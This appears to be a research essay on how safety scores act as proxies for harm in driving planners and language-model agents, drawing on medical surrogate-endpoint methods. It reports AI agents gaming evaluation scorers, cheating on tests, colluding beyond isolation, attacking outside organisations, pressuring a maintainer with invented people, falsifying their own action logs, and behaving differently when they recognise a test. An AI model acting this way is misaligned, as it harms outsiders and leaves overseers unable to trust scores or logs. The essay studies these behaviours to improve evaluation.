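| Failure | In driving planners | In language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences the score ignores | Wrong-way driving cost almost no points | The same, with larger consequences |
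| Pass marks that hide differences | Rides became rougher without failing the comfort check | Similar: success rates rose while consistency hardly improved |
| Tests that don't react | Replayed traffic could make cautious planners look better | Similar: agents that refuse a single request may give in later |
| Training on the score | Some planners drove the wrong way more often afterwards | Similar: agents often cheat on scored tasks, but the link to training is less direct |
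| Dependence on the execution interface | Gains reversed when the controller was removed | Only hints so far for safety scores |

### An attack that the score could not show

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in software to obtain a flag, data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

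The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning. This count is approximate because METR had language models classify the reasoning and didn't have time to check the results in detail. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

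In OpenAI's setup, ExploitGym's score depended on whether an agent submitted the right flag. The agents had found a way to produce correct flags without exploiting the vulnerability, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them. Submitting such a flag would have counted as a success and withholding it as an ordinary failure, so neither result would have revealed an attack on another company. A success on an impossible task would have looked suspicious only to someone who knew the task was impossible.

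A compliance rate would have revealed the attack if its rules covered attacks on outsiders, but it would still have looked good, because the 700 attackers were less than 4% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The average over all agents is a poor measure of how agents behave once they are in contact with each other.

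*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the same investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. The main model involved was an internal one.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests later that month. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, each working in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions from 10 of the runs, all on the live internet and targeting real people and organisations.

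| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

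The challenge's score depends on whether the agent finds the protected data, so a run with an unsanctioned action could have been scored as a success or a failure. Inspecting the simulated network after the run, as VERIHARM-BENCH inspects the final state of a computer, would have missed effects on a project outside that network. AISI discovered the problem because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine.

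These figures don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible within the rules, but agents also went beyond the rules in some correctly configured runs.

The runs weren't independent either, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Applied to the 44 clean runs of the other five models, RAND's formula for failure-free miles would rule out only failure rates above 6.6%, and even that limit would be too low if the runs influenced each other.

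### One model with three scores

Agents can also break a benchmark's rules, and the evaluator must decide how to count the result. METR (2026) faced this decision when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

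Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. The table shows its success rate under three ways of counting, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
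| Leave out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | None given |

In the example, the time horizon is below, at or above 16 hours, although the model did the same things in each case.

Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual method, could underestimate a model that would have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Excluding runs with cheating avoids this, but the remaining tasks may be unrepresentative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gives a model the same credit for finding a shortcut as for doing the work.

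The choice also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol appears somewhat worse or far better than Claude Mythos Preview, which had an earlier result of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed runs can greatly affect the result.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

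### What a success rate hides

Even when nobody cheats, a success rate can hide important differences, as a pass on NAVSIM's comfort check does. An agent that makes a formatting error and an agent that deletes the user's files both get a 0 for the task.

A success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a consistency score. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then:

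consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest. Every p is 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. Another agent has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its true consistency is 0. Both have a success rate of 50%, but a company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always solves. With only five attempts per task, as in the study, the second agent's measured consistency would be about 0.2 on average, because chance makes some of its results look consistent.

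Rabanser and colleagues found that models released over 24 months became much more accurate but only a little more consistent. The comparison with driving is imperfect, because the models' consistency mostly lagged behind their accuracy, whereas Plan-R1's ride got worse. Still, someone looking only at passes would have missed both problems.

### When the test answers back

A benchmark that sends an agent one harmful request and records whether it refuses resembles an open-loop driving test. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) found that eight leading models often refused illegal tasks when asked directly, but none kept refusing when a simulated user persisted and adapted to their answers.

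This is a worst-case test. Few users are so determined, so the result doesn't predict how often agents will help criminals. But it does show that an agent's refusal of one request is weak evidence that it will keep refusing in a longer conversation.

Other agents can also be part of a test's environment. Tests of isolated ExploitGym agents could not have shown how readily they would join a group. In driving, reactive traffic sometimes makes a bold planner look safer. The language-model examples here all suggest that interaction makes agents more dangerous, but they involve a hostile user and a group of agents that formed by accident. Ordinary users who correct mistakes might make an agent safer than its score on a fixed test suggests.

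### Cheating and training

A coding agent can pass a test without solving the task. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts any list of names, and the test tries it on three lists. The agent could write a function that only recognises those three lists and returns stored answers, which would pass the test but fail on any other list. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often hard-code answers in this way or attack the tests themselves.

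The frequency depends on the tasks. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks, in which the rules limit what an agent may attack. All five models in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

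| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure is 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. All the rates are lower bounds, because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

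These measurements are of finished models, so they are less direct evidence about training than Zhu and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons of planners. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and infers that training methods strongly influence the rate. That inference is plausible, but it rests on only five models from two developers.

OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. This shows that the behaviour can appear during training, but not whether the rewards made it more common. A developer could test that by comparing how often a model cheats before and after training on automatically scored tasks.

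Training can also make cheating harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal an intention to cheat. If a developer penalised every mention of cheating in that reasoning, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore regards OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning as a good sign.

Written reasoning is already an unreliable guide to what a model has done. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cases. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

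### The software around the model

A language model acts through other software, called a scaffold, which supplies instructions and tools, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The scaffold's role is roughly that of the controller in a car, so a model's safety score might depend on its scaffold, as the planners' gains depended on NAVSIM's controller.

METR's experience gives some support to this. It believes the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Such differences may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate in METR's tests but came second to GPT-5.4 in AISI's, though the tasks and the models compared also differed.

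Rabanser and colleagues deliberately changed the format of an agent's tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. They measured the effect as:

robustness = the smaller of 1 and (success rate with changed tools / original success rate)

Most models scored close to 1, so these changes hardly affected their ability to complete tasks. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect on many of them. But this formula measures task success, not safety. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with either set of tools, but breaks a rule in 2% of runs with the original set and 6% with the new one. Its robustness score is 1 even though its violation rate has tripled. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they warn that others could give quite different results.

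A safety filter can block a dangerous command before it has any effect, just as NAVSIM's controller smooths out a planned zigzag. A good score with the filter on may reflect the filter more than the model, and the score could fall if a customer used the same model without it. AISI's incident involved models with their filters off, so its result may not carry over to the same models with filters on.

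### No agreed distance to harm

Cars have to come close before they collide, and engineers can measure the gap in metres, but there is no equivalent distance between a safe command and a harmful one. A command that empties a temporary folder may differ by one word from a command that empties a customer database. An agent can work for hours without any sign of danger and then cause all the harm in a single step.

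Some of these steps are hard or impossible to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A car that comes too close to another can usually still brake, but an agent that has sent a confidential file to a stranger cannot undo the disclosure.

The list of possible harms is also open-ended. NAVSIM's designers could add a check for the direction of travel once they realised that their score ignored it. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving members of the public, because the instruction had not seemed necessary. An evaluator can add that rule now, but agents may still cause harms that nobody has listed.

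Finally, a driving simulator records a car's motion whatever the planner does, but a language-model agent may be able to alter the record of its own actions. In the ExploitGym runs, METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, because agents had interfered with how the system reported their commands. The cases METR noticed were small tests and easy to spot. But most safety scores for agents depend on a record of what the agent did, so a judge that reads a false record will score the agent incorrectly.

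### Recognising a test

A planner scored on recorded scenes has no obvious reason to drive better because someone is testing it. A language model may find clues in its instructions or files that it is in a test, and it may act differently as a result. Let r be the share of tests that an agent recognises, a its violation rate when it recognises one, and b its violation rate when it doesn't. Then:

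measured violation rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never breaks a rule in them, but breaks a rule in 5% of the runs it believes are real. The measured violation rate would be 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% expected in real use.

The measured rate can also overstate the danger. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests, treats those as games and breaks a rule in 10% of them, but breaks it in only 1% of other runs. The measured rate is then 9.1%, about nine times the rate in real work, provided that the agent never mistakes real work for a test. AISI could not establish when its agents were treating the situation as fiction and describes the evidence so far as mixed, but the people the agents contacted were real.

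METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. METR says it might become more worried if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because they may have learned to avoid detection. An improved safety score is therefore harder to interpret for an agent than for a planner. A planner that stops hitting cars in a simulator may still hit them on the road, but its improvement in the simulator does not come from having detected that it was being tested.

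### Could reversibility replace time-to-collision?

Time-to-collision (TTC) is useful because an engineer can compare it with the time a driver needs to react. A similar comparison is possible for actions that someone can undo for a limited period:

recovery margin = time until the change becomes permanent − time until someone notices and reverses it

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file and someone tries to restore it two days later. If the company keeps deleted files for 30 days, the margin is 28 days. If it keeps them for only 24 hours, the margin is minus one day and the file is lost. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so the margin depends on the company's backups and monitoring as well as on the agent.

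AISI's incident shows why the time taken to notice a problem matters. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's monitoring flagged one of them on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. If a safeguard had allowed only a day to reverse a change, that period could have expired before anyone knew there was a problem. With GitHub, which hosted the project, AISI removed what the agent had left there, but it could not undo the messages to real people.

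A developer could report the share of an agent's writes that are irreversible, or the share with a negative margin. Both are easier to compute than the harm itself, but neither reflects how much each action matters. Sending a birthday message is irreversible but harmless, while a reversible change to a hospital's medication records could injure a patient before anyone reverses it. Nobody has the records needed to convert either share into expected harm.

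### Permissions and blocked attempts

Another candidate is the scope of an agent's permissions, or what the system around it allows it to read, change or send. A developer knows this before the agent runs and can compare it with what the task requires. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but this also let them contact strangers. The extra access was a warning sign whether or not anything went wrong.

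Permissions are more like a speed limit on a robot arm than like TTC. They limit the possible harm whatever the policy does, but they can't show which of two agents with the same access is safer. They also limit harm only to the extent that they are enforced. For example, the ExploitGym agents had no permission to communicate with each other, but this restriction wasn't effectively enforced.

Attempts to exceed permissions vary between agents. In one misconfigured AISI task, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Such attempts are probably the closest software equivalent to near misses, and a developer could count them per thousand runs.

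The conversion rate from attempts to harm depends on the barrier and on the agent's persistence. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of attempts. An agent that tries once and gives up has a 1% chance of getting through. If an agent makes 50 different attempts and each has an independent 1% chance, it gets through with a probability of:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

If the developer counts runs with a blocked attempt, both agents have one, but the second is about 39 times as likely to cause a breach. Counting every attempt would distinguish them, but would still miss an agent that gets around the barrier without triggering an alert.

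### Interruptions and approvals

Many agents ask a person to approve certain actions, and people can interrupt an agent that seems to be going wrong. Like the rate of disengagements in road tests, the rate of interruptions depends on how cautious the person is. A falling interruption rate could mean that the agent has improved or that its user has stopped watching.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who catches every harmful request can have nearly the same rate as one who catches none. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and two of them are harmful. A careful reviewer rejects both and approves 99%, while a reviewer who clicks "yes" every time approves 100%.

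These rates also cover only the actions that reach a person. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. An approval rate would not include that purchase. METR searched roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

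One agent asked the other agents on the message board for approval before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and one of them vetoed the email as social engineering.

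## How can a proxy be tested before anyone relies on it?

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because it can take years to find out whether a heart drug saves lives but only weeks to measure its effect on blood pressure. They call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint, and statisticians have identified the conditions under which it can stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. The same conditions apply to learned policies, with a change of driver, model or training method in place of the medical treatment.

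### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required a surrogate to capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Prentice stated the criterion for rates that change over time, but its core is:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Prentice required a surrogate to help predict the outcome. He also required that, once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction.

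In driving, Z might be the driver (a human or a planner), S the severity of a conflict, and Y a crash. The criterion then requires a conflict of a given severity to be equally likely to end in a crash whoever is driving. The planner that halved conflicts but doubled crashes violates this requirement, because its conflicts were four times as likely to become crashes.

Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows how demanding it is to test a proxy. Researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that other cancers were rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer had the same risk of dying whether or not they had attended screening.

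Choosing a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold involves a similar compromise. At 4 seconds, drivers still have plenty of time to respond differently, so the risk of a crash depends on who is driving. At 0.5 seconds, hardly any driver can change the outcome, so the risk is probably much the same for all drivers. But such encounters are nearly as rare as crashes, so counting them instead saves the developer little time.

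Whether a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion also depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a prompt-injection score might be valid for comparing two filters meant to block planted instructions, but not for comparing two agents that differ in how carelessly they delete files. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measurements would ever meet the criterion.

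If a treatment changes the outcome, it must also change any surrogate that meets the criterion. But a change in the surrogate doesn't guarantee a change in the outcome, according to a paper by Berger quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist.

Suppose an old planner has 10,000 encounters, each with a lowest time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. A new planner has 9,900 encounters at 5 seconds and 100 at 0.5 seconds. For both planners, the chance of a crash in an encounter is zero at 5 seconds, 1 in 10,000 at 3 seconds and 1 in 20 at 0.5 seconds. The risk depends only on TTC, so the criterion holds exactly. The average lowest TTC rises from 3 to almost 5 seconds, but the expected number of crashes rises from one to five.

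### The heart drugs that raised deaths

After a heart attack, people with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore had good reason to hope that suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients with at least six premature beats an hour.

The researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed their irregular heartbeats. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the drug group had already responded well on the surrogate.

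The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when they saw the death rates. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final figures after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took the drugs.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analyses how this can happen. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. Write S¹ and Y¹ for the surrogate and outcome with the treatment, and S⁰ and Y⁰ for those without it, with higher values being better:

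1. P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s, for a = 0 and a = 1
2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s
3. P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s

In the heart trial, the third condition is the most likely to have failed. Among patients with equally regular heartbeats, those on the drugs were probably more likely to die, because the drugs did some other damage that the researchers never identified.

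For a planner, the first condition means that encounters with better scores are less likely to end in a crash. The second means that the new version shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, which the planner with 100 very close encounters did not do. A developer can check the second condition before release by comparing the full distributions instead of the averages.

The third condition requires the new version to be at least as safe as the old one at every score. Testing this directly would need crash records for the new version, which don't exist yet. A developer can still look for violations by changing one step of the scoring chain at a time, as Zhu and colleagues did, to find dangerous behaviour that leaves the score the same. Finding none would be weaker evidence than a crash record, because the search covers only behaviours somebody thought of.

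### Do changes in the proxy predict changes in harm?

A surrogate can predict which patients will do well and still be useless for choosing a treatment. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate individual-level surrogacy, in which the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome, from trial-level surrogacy, in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Testing the second takes many randomised trials. For each trial, researchers estimate both effects and then fit a line:

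effect on outcome = α + β × effect on surrogate + error

R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line explains. It is 1 if the surrogate predicts every trial's result perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help predict the results at all.

| Setting | Surrogate → outcome | Trials | R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery → survival without relapse or similar events | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
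| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Survival without disease → survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Survival without progression → survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Survival without progression → survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, patients with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events seen in other patients. But treatments that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably improve long-term results.

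A proxy can correlate with an outcome across patients even if a treatment that improves the proxy doesn't improve the outcome. Buyse and colleagues explain this partly by confounding, since patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment. In driving, quiet roads produce fewer conflicts and fewer crashes, so conflicts and crashes can be correlated across trips even if a software update that reduces conflicts doesn't reduce crashes.

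Doctors also act on the surrogate. They may give stronger drugs to patients who still have cancer at surgery, which narrows the difference in survival between treatments. A car company might similarly respond to a poor score by keeping the new version on slower roads. Its crash rate could then stay low, making the score look like a false alarm.

For learned policies, each "trial" would be a comparison of two versions on the same kinds of road. The difficulty is mileage. If two versions have n₁ and n₂ crashes over equal distances, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of their crash rates is:

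√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Just to distinguish a 20% reduction in crashes from chance with 95% confidence, a company would need about 174 crashes with the old version and 139 with the new one. At the rate of reportable crashes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gives for Waymo, that would take about 136 million miles on each version. A fleet driving two million miles a week would need well over a year per version, and the comparison would supply only one point for the line.

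With few data points, the result is very uncertain. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* reports simulations in which the true trial-level R² was 0.90. With five trials of 60 patients each, the 95% interval typically ran from 0.40 to nearly 1. Increasing each trial to 300 patients raised the lower limit only to 0.50.

Developers can run many more comparisons in a simulator, where crashes hurt no one. These comparisons test whether changes in an open-loop score predict changes in simulated driving. The relationship within one design can differ from the correlation across designs. Among Guo and colleagues' checkpoints of one planner, those with better collision subscores tended to perform worse in closed-loop driving.

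### How much can eight systems settle?

The best evidence that NAVSIM's PDM Score predicts closed-loop driving is a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two across eight planners. Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002, which is strong evidence that the true correlation isn't zero but doesn't show that it is close to 0.90.

An approximate interval comes from Fisher's z-transformation, with a standard error that Bonett and Wright proposed for rank correlations in 2000. For a correlation r among n systems:

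z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error = √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

With r = 0.90 and n = 8, z is 1.472 and the standard error is 0.530. The 95% interval for z is 1.472 ± 1.96 × 0.530, or 0.433 to 2.511. Converting back with r = tanh(z) gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.99 for the rank correlation.

If the true correlation were 0.99, a developer could use PDMS to choose between almost any two planners, but if it were 0.41, the developer would often choose the wrong one. If the observed correlation stayed at 0.90, testing about 42 planners would raise the lower confidence limit to 0.80.

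The formula is rough for so small a sample, and it assumes that the planners are independent draws from a larger population. They aren't fully independent, because some come from related teams, whose designs may succeed or fail together. Zhenxin Li, for instance, is an author of three of the planners (Hydra-MDP, Hydra-NeXt and DriveSuprim).

The same calculation would have shown how uncertain the apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks was before it disappeared in a larger sample. The original correlation, based on the first seven models, was −0.64, with an interval from −0.95 to +0.31 that includes zero.

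### Convergent and discriminant checks

Without outcome records, researchers can still check whether a score measures what its name suggests. They can use a convergent check to see whether two tests of the same thing agree, and a discriminant check to see whether the score also reflects things it isn't supposed to measure. Campbell and Fiske introduced both checks in 1959 for psychological tests.

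Bench2Drive's comfort score failed a discriminant check because it mostly tracked how long a car stood still. The check did not require crash data.

In the audit of agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues planned to check whether scores on the two prompt-injection tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, correlate. The check was inconclusive because only five models had AgentDojo results. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.90 among five models would have an interval that includes zero.

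Two scores can also agree in a convergent check only because they share components, as PDMS and nuPlan's closed-loop score do. Agreement is more convincing between tests that work differently, such as a simulator's collision count and a test driver's record of takeovers.

### From human drivers to automated ones

Some evidence about human drivers should carry over to machines, since both obey the same physics. A causal graph helps identify which evidence. In this diagram, an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second.

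Davis and Gao (2019), in *Vehicle Automation and Transportability of Crash Modification Factors*, applied this idea to road improvements. A crash modification factor is the number by which an improvement multiplies crashes, so a factor of 0.7 means 30% fewer. Existing factors come from roads with human drivers. Davis and Gao concluded that these factors can in principle be transferred to automated vehicles if someone can describe how the improvement works. Their example was a signal that stops traffic for pedestrians, on a hypothetical road where cars brake automatically.

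Gao (2024), in *Surrogate-based Transferability of Crash Modification Factors*, extended the method to surrogates. Researchers learn how a surrogate s relates to crashes in one setting and how the road improvement x affects s in the other, then combine the two:

P(crash | x, automated) = Σ P(crash | s, human) × P(s | x, automated)

The sum is over all values of s. The formula is valid only if every path in the graph from the improvement or the change of driver to the crash passes through s, and no unmeasured factor influences both s and the crash.

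TTC alone doesn't meet this condition. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, TTC is 2 seconds whether a human or a computer is driving. With braking at 7 m/s², a human who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 39 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian, while a computer that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs about 24 metres and stops in time. The graph therefore has a path from the driver to the crash that goes through reaction time and bypasses TTC.

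If s includes speed, distance, reaction time and braking, the arrow no longer bypasses it. Given all four, physics determines whether the car stops, so that part of the evidence transfers. Researchers still have to measure the automated car's reaction times, including the rare cases in which it never detects the pedestrian. They also need the correct graph, and they may not be able to detect a missing arrow from data alone.

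Nobody has an equally trustworthy graph for software agents. Whether a careless command leads to a customer's loss depends on backups, permissions and other people, all of which differ from one company to the next.

### Checks before and after release

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, even if nobody has been hurt.

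For instance, a safety case might include the claim that the car loses track of a pedestrian for more than half a second in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. If a fleet records 30 such lapses in 100,000 encounters, the claim is wrong and the company has to revise the software or the argument. Three lapses in 10,000 encounters would be weaker evidence, because a car with a true rate of one in 10,000 would have at least that many about 8% of the time.

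UL 4600 lets developers choose their own indicators and thresholds, so a company can carefully monitor the wrong ones. It would help to add an indicator that tests the proxy itself. For example, if the safety case depends on at most 1% of conflicts ending in contact, the company can monitor that percentage and find out when it exceeds 1%.

Once a fleet has driven enough miles, its crash rate can be compared with a human benchmark, provided that the benchmark matches where the fleet drives. If humans had four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, a fleet with the same rates that drove only on city streets could cut its overall rate from 4 to 2.5 by moving half its driving to freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* therefore uses police reports and mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to give separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets,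 broken down by crash type and severity.

A company also has to repeat these checks, because a surrogate can stop being valid. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival became a much poorer guide to overall survival, plausibly because doctors had gained effective treatments to give after the cancer progressed. For a planner, a new training method is the change most likely to break the link between the proxy and safety, especially if the method optimises the proxy. Smaller changes can matter too, as when Waymo's revised predictions made its cars drive around school buses. A sensible routine is to rerun the easier checks after every update. After a major update, the company would also treat the conversion rate as unknown and release the new version to a small part of the fleet first.

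### An outcome record for software agents

Software agents accumulate experience faster than cars do. By RAND's formula, 300,000 independent runs without harm would show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in at most one run in 100,000. A company whose agents make a million runs a day would reach that total in about seven hours.

It is hard to know which runs caused harm. If monitoring detects only a tenth of harmful runs, a clean record that would otherwise limit the harm rate to one in 100,000 limits it only to one in 10,000. Evaluators would therefore have to estimate how many harmful runs their records miss, for example by auditing a random sample of runs and contacting the people affected. They would also need logs that the agent cannot alter, and they would have to wait before counting a run as harmless, since a customer may not notice a missing file for weeks.

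An incident record could connect harm with proxies only if each entry included the model version, the surrounding software, the filters and permissions in force, and the proxy readings from the same run, such as blocked attempts. The record would also have to include harmless runs, because a rate of harm can't be calculated without the total number of runs.

Existing reporting schemes mainly supply the list of incidents, and only the most serious ones. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so an agent that deleted a small firm's customer database would not normally qualify. The reports are also exempt from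 the state's public-records law.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property as well as to health, so it could cover more of the damage that agents do. The public AI Incident Database has a lower threshold for inclusion, but it relies heavily on news coverage and so omits incidents that no one reported.

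None of the three collects the number of ordinary runs, which a validation study would need. The UK AI Security Institute's report on its own agents does give the number of runs for each model alongside the unsanctioned actions, but it covers only 122 runs of a single test.
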